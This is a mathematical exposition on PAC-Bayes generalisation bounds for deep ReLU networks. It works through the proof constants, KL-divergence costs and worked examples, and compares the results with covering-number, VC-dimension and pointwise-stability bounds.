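5. Bound the KL divergence of Q̃ by that of Q. Let Q′ be Q restricted to the weight vectors outside S. Splitting the integral for KL(Q‖P) into the parts inside and outside S gives

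   KL(Q‖P) = Z·KL(Q̃‖P) + (1 − Z)·KL(Q′‖P) − H(Z)

   where H(Z) = −Z ln Z − (1 − Z) ln(1 − Z) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Z. A KL divergence is never negative, so we can drop the middle term. Since H(Z) is at most ln 2 and Z is at least 1/2,

   KL(Q̃‖P) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + H(Z))/Z ≤ 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1)

6. Substitute this into step 4. The complexity term becomes

   4√( (KL(Q‖P) + 1 + ½ ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) )

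   and 1 + ½ ln(2m/δ) is less than ln(6m/δ), which completes the proof.

The five animal pictures from the first section illustrate step 3. Their margins under w are 3.0, 2.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −1.0. If γ = 1, v can change each score by less than 0.25 and each margin by less than 0.5. At level 0.5, the pictures with margins 3.0 and 2.0 never count as mistakes under v, and the picture with margin −1.0 always does. The other two may count, depending on v. The margin loss of v at level 0.5 is therefore between 1/5, which is the ordinary training error of w, and 3/5, which is the margin loss of w at γ = 1.

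Step 2 differs slightly from the published proof, which uses an inequality that compares absolute gaps between scores. An absolute gap can stay the same when two classes swap order, so that inequality alone does not control the margin. The signed inequality holds for the same reason, and Liao and colleagues write it out in full, including the case in which the runner-up class changes.

The proof uses the same three margin levels as the proofs for linear separators but handles harmful noise differently, although Neyshabur and colleagues call it essentially the same. Langford and Shawe-Taylor kept the whole posterior and added the probability of harmful noise, ε, to the error. With ε as large as one half, their bound would be uninformative. Step 1 removes the harmful noise from the posterior before applying the PAC-Bayes theorem, which increases the KL term somewhat but adds no error. However,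 the restricted posterior must be the same for all examples, so the perturbation condition requires a single set of weight vectors that is harmless on every input. Later papers have weakened this requirement.

Margin levels also avoid a difficulty with the more obvious way to derandomise, which is to keep the ordinary error and add two corrections for the noise's effect on the training error and on the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, explain that both corrections are small only if the network resists noise on training and test data alike. The first correction can be measured, but the second depends on the unknown distribution. The margin argument needs neither correction, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, because the gap between levels 0 and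 γ already allows for the effect of the noise.

### Where the constants come from

The condition uses γ/4 because two scores can move in opposite directions. If the correct class's score falls by almost γ/4 and another class's score rises by almost γ/4, the margin shrinks by almost γ/2. For a two-class predictor with a single output, the margin changes only as much as the output does, so a bound of γ/2 is enough.

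Even with many classes, the γ/4 condition is stricter than the proof requires. Noise that raises every score by the same large amount breaks the condition but changes no margin. Biggs and Guedj therefore put their condition on the margins, which improves the constants in some of their bounds and removes a factor equal to the number of classes.

The proof uses γ/2 as the intermediate level because this choice allows the largest change in margins from the noise. With a general level s, step 3 would require the noise to change margins by less than both s and γ − s, and the smaller of these limits is largest at s = γ/2.

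The 4 in front of the square root is 2√2 from the PAC-Bayes theorem multiplied by √2 from the doubled KL divergence. The 6 absorbs the 1 added in step 6, since 1 + ln(2m/δ) equals ln(2em/δ) and 2e is about 5.44. The lemma also replaces half a logarithm with a whole one, which simplifies the formula but loosens the bound slightly.

### How much KL divergence the bound can afford

Take m = 60,000, the size of the training set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let δ = 0.05. Then ln(6m/δ) is 15.8. If the KL divergence is 100, the lemma adds

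4√( (100 + 15.8)/59,999 ) ≈ 0.18

to the training margin loss. Even a KL divergence of zero would add 0.065. To add no more than 0.1, the KL divergence must be at most about 22, and once it exceeds about 3,730 the added term alone is greater than 1 and the bound is vacuous. In general, the KL divergence has to stay below (m − 1)/16 − ln(6m/δ), or a little less than one unit for every 16 training examples.

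For the Gaussian prior and noise of the first section, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so the limit of 3,730 means that ‖w‖ can be at most about 86σ. In a network with a million weights, the root-mean-square weight is ‖w‖/1,000. The noise in each weight would have to be more than eleven times as large as a typical weight and still leave every score almost unchanged at least half of the time. Nagarajan and Kolter instead centre the prior at the random initial weights, which do not depend on the training data. This replaces ‖w‖ with the distance the weights move during training, which is usually smaller.

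Some of the difficulty comes from the version of the PAC-Bayes theorem in step 4. Liao and colleagues use one whose complexity term is a quarter the size, and obtain

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + √( (2KL(w + u‖P) + ln(8m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Here 8 replaces 6 because they keep the exact entropy bound, ln 2, instead of rounding it up to 1. Maurer's binary theorem also fits into step 4. If L_0(f_w) is greater than L̂_γ(f_w), then

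kl( L̂_γ(f_w) ‖ L_0(f_w) ) ≤ ( 2KL(w + u‖P) + ln(8√m/δ) ) / m

and otherwise there is nothing to prove. The table compares the resulting bounds on the true error when m = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and every training margin exceeds γ:

| KL(w + u‖P) | Lemma 1 | Tighter square-root theorem | Binary theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 4.2% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 52.0% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| 3,730 | 99.9% | 25.0% | 11.7% |
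| 10,000 | vacuous | 40.8% | 28.4% |
| 60,000 | vacuous | vacuous | 86.5% |

At a training margin loss of 5 per cent and a KL divergence of 100, the three bounds are 22.6, 9.2 and 7.0 per cent. Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), gives another PAC-Bayes inequality that is sharp at low error, then weakens it to the square-root form before proving the lemma. The sharper inequality would give 0.7 per cent in the first row of the table.

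So the printed constants make Lemma 1 much looser than its proof requires. But even with the tighter square-root theorem, the noise in the million-weight network would have to be nearly three times the size of a typical weight.

### Requiring a probability other than one half

Suppose the condition requires harmless noise with probability at least z instead of 1/2. Steps 1 to 4 don't change, and step 5 gives

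KL(Q̃‖P) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + H(z))/z

For KL(Q‖P) = 100, with m and δ as before and the square-root theorem of step 4, the results are:

| Required probability z | Bound on KL(Q̃‖P) | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,003 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.12 |

These figures assume a fixed σ. A stricter requirement may need a smaller σ, which raises KL(Q‖P), so the best z depends on how much the effect of the noise varies between draws. Consider a linear classifier with a single output, 1,000 weights and inputs of length at most 1. The noise can change an output by at most the length of u, which hardly varies with this many weights. It is below 31.6σ in half of draws and below 32.5σ in 90 per cent of them. Raising z from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore requires a σ about 3 per cent smaller, which makes KL(Q‖P) about 6 per cent larger. The factor 1/z falls from 2 to 1.11,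 so 0.5 is convenient here but not the best choice.

For Gaussian noise, we can often avoid the factor 1/z altogether. Suppose that S is symmetric around w, so that w − u belongs to S whenever w + u does. Inside S, the log ratio of the densities of Q̃ and P is

ln(1/Z) + (‖w‖² + 2w·u)/(2σ²)

The term w·u still averages to zero because of the symmetry, and we get

KL(Q̃‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(1/Z)

Removing the harmful half of the noise now adds at most ln 2, or about 0.7, to the KL divergence instead of doubling it. At a KL divergence of 100, this reduces the bound's added term from 0.18 to 0.12. In a nonlinear model, the full set of harmless weight vectors may not be symmetric, but the proof works for any subset of it with probability at least one half. Limiting the length of the noise, for example, gives a symmetric subset.

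The version of the lemma in Neyshabur's thesis achieves part of this saving. It has ln(4m/δ) instead of ln(6m/δ), and it integrates q ln(q/p), where p is the density of P, over only the harmless set. If that set is symmetric and has probability one half, the integral is half of the full KL divergence, which cancels the doubling. The added term in the same example is then 0.13.

### Choosing γ after seeing the data

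The lemma fixes γ before the training set is drawn, because step 4 applies the PAC-Bayes theorem to a loss that depends on γ. In practice, people would rather choose γ afterwards. As Lemire Paquin and colleagues note, gradient methods cannot minimise the margin loss directly. This loss only counts examples, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. People therefore train with a different loss and only learn later what margins they achieved.

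Computing the bound for many values of γ and reporting the lowest is valid only with a correction, generally a union bound over a grid like the one for σ. If we list K values of γ in advance, the logarithm becomes ln(6mK/δ). Each value of γ can have its own prior, with σ chosen to match.

If we round γ down to a grid value γ′, the noise must move every score by less than γ′/4. If the effect of the noise is proportional to σ, the KL divergence grows by a factor of up to (γ/γ′)².

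A fine grid adds less to the bound than a coarse one. Suppose the largest γ of interest is 1,000 times the smallest. If each grid value is twice the one before, ten values are enough, but rounding γ to a grid value can quadruple the KL divergence. In the example with m = 60,000 and a KL divergence of 100, the added term could rise from 0.18 to 0.33. If each value is only 1 per cent larger than the one before, the grid needs 695 values. That adds 6.5 to the logarithm, but rounding γ raises the KL divergence by at most about 2 per cent, so the added term is still about 0.18.

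A network whose last layer is linear does not need a grid over γ, because dividing that layer's weights by γ divides every score by γ. The rescaled network makes the same predictions, and its margin loss at level 1 equals the original network's margin loss at level γ. Since the lemma holds for every w at once, we can fix the margin at 1 in advance and apply the lemma to the rescaled weights. We still need a grid over σ. Biggs and Guedj use this kind of rescaling for linear predictors, but for deep ReLU networks they take a union bound over both margins and noise levels.

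*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a bound that holds for every γ > 0 at once. The proof uses covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate every network in a class. Neyshabur and colleagues state their network theorem for a γ fixed in advance, so anyone who chooses γ from the observed margins has to add the correction.

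## Meeting the condition in a deep ReLU network

To apply the lemma to a neural network, one has to find noise that moves every score by less than γ/4 on every input at least half of the time. Neyshabur and colleagues do this for a network with d layers,

f_w(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ( … φ(W_1 x)))

where each W_i is a matrix of weights and φ is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs have length at most B. The width h must be at least as large as every dimension of every matrix, including the number of inputs, because the noise bound below depends on the larger side of each matrix. The formula has no bias terms, but Yi and colleagues absorb them into the weights by adding a constant 1 to the input.

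The final bound uses two norms of each matrix. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the most that W can stretch a unit vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂², called the stable rank, is 1 for a matrix that responds to only one input direction and h for an orthogonal h × h matrix, which preserves the length of every vector.

### How far noise can move the output

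Add a noise matrix U_i to each W_i, and suppose that ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ ‖W_i‖₂/d in every layer. Lemma 2 of the paper states that for every input x of length at most B,

|f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)| ≤ eB (∏‖W_i‖₂) Σ ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂

The left side is the Euclidean length of the change in the score vector. No single score can change by more than that, so the perturbation condition holds if the right side is below γ/4 with probability at least one half.

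The proof follows the error through the layers. Let a_i be the output of layer i before the ReLU, let a_i′ be the same output with noise in the weights, and let Δ_i be the length of a_i′ − a_i. At the next layer,

a′_{i+1} − a_{i+1} = (W_{i+1} + U_{i+1})(φ(a_i′) − φ(a_i)) + U_{i+1} φ(a_i)

The first term is the error from earlier layers, and the second is the new error from the noise in this layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and it never lengthens a vector. Therefore

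Δ_{i+1} ≤ (‖W_{i+1}‖₂ + ‖U_{i+1}‖₂) Δ_i + ‖U_{i+1}‖₂ |a_i|

By assumption, the bracket is at most (1 + 1/d)‖W_{i+1}‖₂. The length of a_i is at most |x| times the product of the first i spectral norms. We can now prove by induction that

Δ_i ≤ (1 + 1/d)^i |x| (∏_{j≤i} ‖W_j‖₂) Σ_{j≤i} ‖U_j‖₂/‖W_j‖₂

For i = 0, both sides are zero because the input is not perturbed. If the inequality holds for i, the first term of the bound on Δ_{i+1} is at most the right-hand side for i + 1 without its last summand. The second term is |x| (∏_{j≤i+1} ‖W_j‖₂) ‖U_{i+1}‖₂/‖W_{i+1}‖₂, which is no larger than that last summand. At i = d, the factor (1 + 1/d)^d is at most e, and the lemma follows.

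A network with one unit per layer shows how tight the lemma can be. If d = 3 and the input and every weight are 1, adding 1/3 to each weight raises the output from 1 to (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37, a change of 1.37, while the lemma allows 2.72. In a wide network, Gaussian noise usually changes the output much less than the lemma allows, because the lemma covers the worst case, in which the noise in each layer acts on the signal in the worst direction and all later layers stretch the error as much as they can.

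### The theorem, and why the layers can share one norm

Combining Lemma 2 with the general lemma gives Theorem 1 of the paper. For a fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every w satisfies

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + O( √( (d²h ln(dh) · B²Φ/γ² + ln(dm/δ)) / m ) )

Φ = (∏‖W_i‖₂²) Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²

The printed version also divides ln(dm/δ) by γ². This makes no sense for large γ, since scaling up the last layer and γ by the same factor would then shrink the bound without changing any prediction. The proof does not divide the logarithm by γ².

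The first step of the proof is to give all layers the same spectral norm. For any a ≥ 0, φ(ax) = aφ(x), so multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves every output unchanged. Let β be the geometric mean of the spectral norms,

β = (∏‖W_i‖₂)^{1/d}

and multiply each W_i by β/‖W_i‖₂. These factors multiply to 1, so the rescaled network computes the same function, but every layer now has spectral norm β. The general lemma holds for all weight vectors at once, so we can apply it to the rescaled weights. Its conclusion also covers the original network, which has the same losses. The value of Φ doesn't change either.

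The rescaling tightens the bound because the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every layer. Suppose three layers have spectral norms of 0.5, 2 and 8 and the same stable rank. Noise that is small compared with the third layer may be large compared with the first, so σ has to be reduced for the whole network to suit the first layer. Under Lemma 2, the KL divergence would be about 17 times as large for these weights as for the rescaled ones, whose layers all have spectral norm 2.

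Lemma 2 also holds for other activation functions that map zero to zero and never increase distances, such as tanh, but the rescaling step needs the ReLU's homogeneity. Liao and colleagues extend the argument to graph networks that lack homogeneity by replacing β with another function of the layer norms. They found no general way to construct such a function, because it depends on the architecture and its perturbation bound.

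### Choosing the noise

Let the entries of each U_i be independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An inequality from Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) gives

Pr( ‖U_i‖₂ > t ) ≤ 2h e^{−t²/(2hσ²)}

The probability that the noise exceeds t in at least one of the d layers is at most d times as large. Setting 2dh e^{−t²/(2hσ²)} equal to 1/2 gives

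t = σ√(2h ln(4dh))

So with probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most t. By Lemma 2, the output then changes by at most eBβ^{d−1} · dt.

We would like to choose σ so that this equals γ/4. However, the prior P has the same σ as the noise, and β depends on the trained weights. The proof therefore uses a number β̃, fixed in advance, and considers only networks with |β − β̃| ≤ β/d. For these networks, β^{d−1} ≤ eβ̃^{d−1}, because (1 − 1/d)^{d−1} is never below 1/e. The output moves by less than γ/4 if

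σ = γ / ( 42 dB β̃^{d−1} √(h ln(4dh)) )

The constant 42 is 4√2 · e² ≈ 41.8, rounded up. One factor of e comes from Lemma 2 and the other from replacing β with β̃.

With the prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so

KL = (882 d²B² β̃^{2d−2} h ln(4dh) / γ²) Σ‖W_i‖_F²

Since β̃^{2d−2} is at most e²β^{2d−2}, and β^{2d−2} Σ‖W_i‖_F² equals Φ, this has the form that appears in the theorem.

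### Covering every β, and a condition the paper does not check

A single β̃ covers only some networks, so the proof takes a union bound over a grid of values, like the earlier one for σ. The grid only has to cover

(γ/2B)^{1/d} ≤ β ≤ (γ√m/2B)^{1/d}

Below this range, β^d B is less than γ/2, so no score can exceed γ/2 in absolute value and every margin is below γ. The training margin loss is then 1, and the theorem holds trivially. Above the range, the theorem also holds trivially because the complexity term exceeds 1.

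The grid is fine enough if every β in the range is within (1/d)(γ/2B)^{1/d} of a grid point. Neyshabur and colleagues use a grid of d·m^{1/(2d)} values, while Liao and colleagues count (d/2)(m^{1/(2d)} − 1). For d = 3 and m = 60,000, these formulas give 19 and 8 values, respectively. A grid of eight values adds only about 2 to the logarithm in the bound.

Lemma 2 requires that ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ β/d, but the original proof never verifies this for its choice of σ. Liao and colleagues supply the missing step. Half of the time or more, the chosen noise satisfies

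‖U_i‖₂ ≤ γ/(4e dBβ^{d−1})

The right side is at most β/d exactly when β^d ≥ γ/(4eB). The lower end of the grid's range guarantees β^d ≥ γ/(2B), which is stronger by a factor of 2e (about 5.4), so the requirement holds for every β in that range.

This spare factor also means that the e in Lemma 2 is larger than necessary. If we replace it with 1.43 and increase the noise to match, each ‖U_i‖₂/β is still at most 0.35/d, so (1 + 0.35/d)^d is below e^{0.35} ≈ 1.42 and the argument still works. The larger noise reduces the KL divergence by a factor of 3.6 for every network.

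### The KL divergence of a small network

Consider a network with three layers of 100 units, 100 inputs and 30,000 weights. Let every input have length at most 1, let every layer have a spectral norm of 1 and a squared Frobenius norm of 20, and let γ = 0.5. Suppose that β = 1 happens to lie on the grid. Then

KL = 882 · 9 · 100 · ln(1,200) · 60 / 0.25 ≈ 1.35 billion

The general lemma needs more than 16 training examples for each unit of KL divergence before its bound falls below 1. Even with no margin errors, this network would therefore need about 22 billion examples. To bring the complexity term down to 0.1, it would need about 2 trillion. With 60,000 examples, the theorem bounds the error rate by about 600.

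The reason is that σ is only about 0.00015, while a typical weight is about 0.045, or 300 times as large. For the bound to be below 1 with 60,000 examples, σ would have to be about 0.09, twice the size of a typical weight.

The KL divergence is a product of these factors:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Half the squared length of the weight vector, ‖w‖²/2 | 30 |
| Requirement that scores move by less than γ/4, (4/γ)² | 64 |
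| Errors adding up over the layers, d² | 9 |
| Bound on the spectral norm of the noise, 2h ln(4dh) | 1,418 |
| The constant in Lemma 2, e² | 7.4 |
| Approximating β by a grid value, e² | 7.4 |

Their product is 1.34 billion, and rounding 41.8 up to 42 accounts for the rest.

Several of these factors are easy to reduce. A grid of 184 values, spaced 1 per cent apart, covers the range of β for 60,000 examples. This grid adds about 5 to the logarithm instead of 2, but removes nearly all of the last factor. The constant in Lemma 2 can also be close to 1 here, because the noise is far below the limit of a third of each layer's spectral norm.

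The bound on the noise contains an unnecessary logarithm. Tropp notes that the logarithm is superfluous for some Gaussian matrices. The spectral norm of an h × h Gaussian matrix with equal variances is close to 2σ√h, and a standard inequality gives a bound of 21.9σ for all three layers together, where the proof uses 37.7σ. The limit on the output's movement can also be loosened. If the vector of scores moves by a distance r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · r. The proof can therefore let the output move by γ/(2√2) instead of γ/4, which halves the KL divergence.

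Together, these changes reduce the KL divergence from 1.35 billion to about 5 million, but the lemma would still require about 80 million examples. Much of the remaining KL divergence comes from the width and depth of the network, the size of its weights relative to the margin, and the worst-case assumptions of Lemma 2. Biggs and Guedj later obtained a better dependence on depth, and Yi and colleagues attribute some of the looseness to using equal noise in all weights.

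A point mass on this network with 32-bit weights has a KL divergence of about 665,000, by the formula in the first section. This is 2,000 times smaller than the value from Theorem 1 and about eight times smaller than the improved value.

The example's spectral norms of 1 also help keep the KL divergence small. If they were 2, with the same stable ranks and γ, the KL divergence would be 2⁶ = 64 times as large. In a ten-layer network, the same change would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. Larger weights usually produce larger margins, which offset some of this growth, but the bound avoids exponential growth with depth only if B∏‖W_i‖₂/γ stays moderate.

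### The covering-number bound

Bartlett and colleagues had posted a similar bound a month before the PAC-Bayes paper appeared. In its revised form, and with inputs of length at most B, it is

L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_γ(f_w) + Õ( (B/(γ√m)) (∏‖W_i‖₂) (Σ (‖W_i‖_{2,1}/‖W_i‖₂)^{2/3})^{3/2} + √(ln(1/δ)/m) )

Here ‖W‖_{2,1} is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors, one for each unit in a layer. The tilde on the O means the formula omits logarithmic factors.

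The proof bounds the covering number of all networks with given norms. It starts with one layer, applied to all training inputs at once. An average of k suitably chosen matrices, each with a single non-zero entry, approximates the layer's output with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. There are finitely many such averages, so counting them bounds the number of approximations needed for the layer.

The second step combines the layers. Let ε_i be the approximation error introduced at layer i, and let X_i be the outputs of that layer on the training set, with approximation X̂_i. In a ReLU network,

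‖X_i − X̂_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖₂ ‖X_{i−1} − X̂_{i−1}‖ + ε_i

This is much like the induction in Lemma 2, with approximation error in place of noise, so the product of spectral norms appears in both bounds. In the third step, a standard integral over approximation accuracies converts the covering number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, which then gives a bound on the true error.

The first version of the covering-number bound used ‖W‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, instead of ‖W‖_{2,1}. If all layers have the same norms, comparing the PAC-Bayes bound with that version reduces to comparing √h‖W‖_F with ‖W‖₁. For a dense matrix with weights of similar size, ‖W‖₁ is about h‖W‖_F, so the PAC-Bayes bound is better by a factor of about √h. The two bounds are similar when each unit has a roughly constant number of significant weights. The covering-number bound is better only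 for even sparser matrices, in which most units have no significant weights.

The revision removed this advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖W‖_{2,1} is never more than √h‖W‖_F, and it is also never more than ‖W‖₁. For the sum over layers, any non-negative numbers a_1, …, a_d satisfy

(Σ a_i^{2/3})^{3/2} ≤ d (Σ a_i²)^{1/2}

So the PAC-Bayes bound follows from the revised covering-number bound, apart from logarithms and constants. The two have the same order when all layers have the same norms and all units have incoming weight vectors of the same length. Bartlett and colleagues write that the PAC-Bayes bound "never improves on" theirs, and Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the revised bound is always better. The remaining advantage of the PAC-Bayes approach was its simpler proof, in which others could try different priors and noise distributions.

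The constants can reverse this ranking. In the three-layer example, suppose all units in a layer have incoming weights of the same length, so that ‖W_i‖_{2,1} = 44.7. The covering-number paper's bound with explicit constants, which applies to norms and a margin fixed in advance, needs about 30 trillion examples to fall below 1, while the PAC-Bayes bound needs 22 billion. Much of the difference comes from simplifications in deriving the covering-number bound. If we keep the tighter logarithm from its proof and choose the cut-off of the integral optimally, the requirement falls to about 100 billion. Neither method gives a useful guarantee for this network, and we cannot determine from an asymptotic comparison which bound is smaller at a realistic sample size.

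Bartlett and colleagues also prove that this kind of analysis cannot avoid the product of spectral norms. The Rademacher complexity of the class of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r grows at least in proportion to r. Their lower bound does not include the sum over layers, so it leaves open whether the sum is necessary.

Both approaches can measure weights from a reference point other than zero. In a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is a natural reference. The Frobenius or (2,1) norm then applies only to each weight matrix's difference from the identity, but the product of spectral norms still involves the full matrices. The rescaling step works less well with a non-zero reference, because rescaling a layer changes its distance from the reference.

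### When norms beat counting weights

The older alternative bounds the error through the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with N weights and d layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that it lies between constant multiples of Nd ln(N/d) and Nd ln N. With d layers of width h, N is about dh², which gives

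L_0(f_w) ≤ L̂_0(f_w) + Õ(√(d²h²/m))

This bound uses the ordinary training error and ignores the size of the weights. To compare it with Theorem 1, suppose that every layer has the same stable rank r, and write K for B²∏‖W_i‖₂²/γ². Without logarithms and constants, the numerator in Theorem 1 is K · d³hr. It is smaller than d²h² when

K · d · r < h

K cannot be very small. A margin can be at most √2 · B∏‖W_i‖₂, so K exceeds 1/2 whenever at least one training example has a margin above γ. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which K stays constant as the network grows. The condition then becomes

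‖W_i‖_F = o( √(h/d) ‖W_i‖₂ )

The stable rank must be small compared with h/d. It can be as large as h, so the matrices need some structure, such as low rank, many similar units or many rows close to zero. A random Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about h/4. With K = 1, such matrices fail the condition K · d · r < h in any network with four or more layers, however wide it is. The authors also conclude that norm-based bounds cannot be expected to beat the VC bound for unstructured random weights.

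The three-layer example has K = 4, d = 3 and r = 20, so K · d · r is 240, which is more than the width of 100. The VC bound therefore has the smaller numerator even before we include the constant of 882 in the KL divergence. If the network were wider than 240 units but had the same norms and margin, Theorem 1 would have the smaller numerator, ignoring constants. The VC numerator grows as h² and the one in Theorem 1 grows as h, so Theorem 1 would have the smaller numerator even with the constants if the network were wide enough, provided that widening it did not increase the stable ranks or reduce the margin relative to the spectral norms.

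## Stability on all inputs at once or on each input separately

For a two-class predictor with a single output, the general lemma requires that

Pr_u( |f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)| < γ/2 for every x ) ≥ 1/2

Call this the uniform condition. Moving "for every x" outside the probability gives a weaker requirement, the pointwise condition:

for every x, Pr_u( |f_{w+u}(x) − f_w(x)| < γ/2 ) ≥ 1 − ε

The pointwise condition allows the harmful draws to differ from one input to the next. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs and 100 equally likely draws, and each draw does harm on exactly one input, a different input for each draw. For each input, 99 per cent of the draws do no harm, so the pointwise condition holds with ε = 0.01. The uniform condition fails because every draw does harm on some input.

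The pointwise condition is enough for a margin bound because error rates are averages over examples. As in Langford and Shawe-Taylor's three-margin argument, at most a share ε of the draws can lift the margin of a misclassified example above γ/2, or pull a margin above γ down to γ/2, so

L_0(w) ≤ E_u[L_{γ/2}(w + u)] + ε

E_u[L̂_{γ/2}(w + u)] ≤ L̂_γ(w) + ε

and a PAC-Bayes theorem connects the two averages over u. Since ε enters the bound as extra error, it has to be tiny, typically about 1/m, whereas the uniform condition tolerates harmful draws half of the time.

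### The cost for a linear predictor

Take the predictor w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, let the inputs fill the unit ball in n dimensions, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. The output changes by u·x, which reaches ‖u‖ for the worst input, so the uniform condition says that ‖u‖ is below γ/2 in at least half of all draws. In high dimensions ‖u‖ is close to σ√n, so

σ ≈ γ/(2√n) and KL = 1/(2σ²) ≈ 2n/γ²

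For a single fixed input, u·x is one Gaussian variable with standard deviation at most σ, however large n is. It exceeds γ/2 in the harmful direction with probability at most e^(−γ²/(8σ²)). Setting this equal to 1/m gives

σ = γ/√(8 ln m) and KL = (4/γ²) ln m

and the dimension has gone.

With n = 1,000, m = 10,000, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the uniform condition needs σ ≈ 0.008, which makes the KL divergence about 8,000. The general lemma then adds

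4√( (8,000 + 14)/9,999 ) ≈ 3.6

to the training margin loss, which is vacuous. Under the pointwise condition σ can be 0.058 and the KL divergence is 147. If every training margin exceeds 0.5, the hard-margin bound of Biggs and Guedj, derived below, limits the true error to about 0.03.

The order of the quantifiers explains only part of this difference. The lemma also rests on a loose PAC-Bayes theorem, and the prior need not have the same standard deviation as the noise. A wider prior, with variance (1 + γ²/4)/n per weight, lowers the KL divergence of the noise from 2n/γ² to (n/2) ln(1 + 4/γ²), by the general Gaussian formula from the first section. The table shows these effects separately. Every training margin exceeds γ, and the first two rows use the noise restricted to its harmless half.

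| Requirement on the noise | KL divergence | Square-root theorem | Binary theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, prior as wide as the noise | 8,000 | vacuous | 55% |
| Uniform, wider prior | 1,430 | vacuous | 13% |
| Pointwise | 147 | 36% | 1.6% |

So with a better prior and a better theorem, the uniform condition can give a useful bound at n = 1,000, but the bound still gets worse as n grows. At n = 10,000 the middle row's bound rises from 13 to 76 per cent, while the pointwise bound stays at 1.6 per cent. Below about 20 dimensions, the uniform condition has the smaller KL divergence, even with the narrower prior, because it requires only half of the draws to be harmless, while the pointwise condition requires all but one in 10,000.

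### Approximating one predictor by another

Biggs and Guedj turn the pointwise condition into a general method. A posterior Q is a (γ, ε)-approximation of a fixed predictor w if, for every labelled example, the margin of a random predictor from Q exceeds w's margin by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε, and falls below it by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε. Their full definition compares two distributions, so it also covers predictors that stay partly random.

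With γ = 0, the smallest possible ε would be the total variation distance between the two distributions of margins, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. For a fixed predictor and a Gaussian distribution centered on it, that distance is usually 1, even if the variance is tiny. The allowance of γ/2 makes the comparison useful.

Given a prior P, let κ be the smallest KL(Q‖P) among the (γ, ε)-approximations Q of w. It measures how complex w is relative to P when we ignore margin differences of less than γ/2. A larger γ or ε admits more posteriors, so it cannot increase κ. Any approximating Q gives an upper bound on κ, so we don't need to find the minimum.

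Their Theorem 1 fixes γ and ε ≤ 1/2 in advance. For m ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

kl( L̂_γ(w) + ε ‖ L_0(w) − ε ) ≤ ( κ + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

unless L_0(w) − ε is already below L̂_γ(w) + ε, in which case there is nothing to prove. The proof applies Maurer's binary theorem to the best Q, with the margin loss at level γ/2, and then uses the two inequalities at the start of this section. The result has the same form as Langford and Shawe-Taylor's three-margin theorem, but w can now be any predictor.

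The theorem has a second part for predictors without margin errors. Again with probability at least 1 − δ, every w with L̂_γ(w) = 0 satisfies

L_0(w) ≤ ( κ + ln(1/δ) ) / m + 4ε ln(1/ε)

This part starts from a PAC-Bayes theorem that Catoni published in 2007. Let p̂ and p be the average training loss and true loss under Q. For any C > 0 chosen in advance,

−ln( 1 − (1 − e^(−C))p ) ≤ C p̂ + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / m

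The printed proof picks the best C, which depends on the unknown true error and so can't be chosen in advance. Taking C = ln(1/ε) repairs this. The left side is then at least (1 − ε)p, and hence at least p − ε. On the right, p̂ is at most ε because w makes no margin errors. Since L_0(w) is at most p + ε, we get

L_0(w) ≤ ( κ + ln(1/δ) ) / m + ε(2 + ln(1/ε))

and for ε ≤ 1/2 the last term is at most 4ε ln(1/ε), as the theorem states.

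### From concentration to a bound for linear predictors

To use Theorem 1, one needs a posterior whose outputs concentrate around those of w. Biggs and Guedj work with sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. A random change X in the output is s²-sub-Gaussian if E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(t²s²/2) for every real t. Markov's inequality then gives

Pr( X > γ/2 ) ≤ e^(−γ²/(8s²))

which serves as ε for a predictor with a single output. With several classes, the margin depends on the difference between two noisy scores, and they give ε = e^(−γ²/(16s²)). This assumes that the difference has twice the variance of one score, which is right if the noise in different scores is independent. If one score tends to rise when another falls, the variance can be up to four times as large, and the 16 has to become 32.

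A sub-Gaussian change must average to zero, so this step covers the predictor whose output is the average output under Q. This is w itself for a linear predictor, but it generally differs from the unperturbed network when the network has several layers. The noise does not have to be Gaussian. An unweighted average of T random members of a vote, each with output +1 or −1, is 1/T-sub-Gaussian, so the sampling argument of Schapire and colleagues is a special case.

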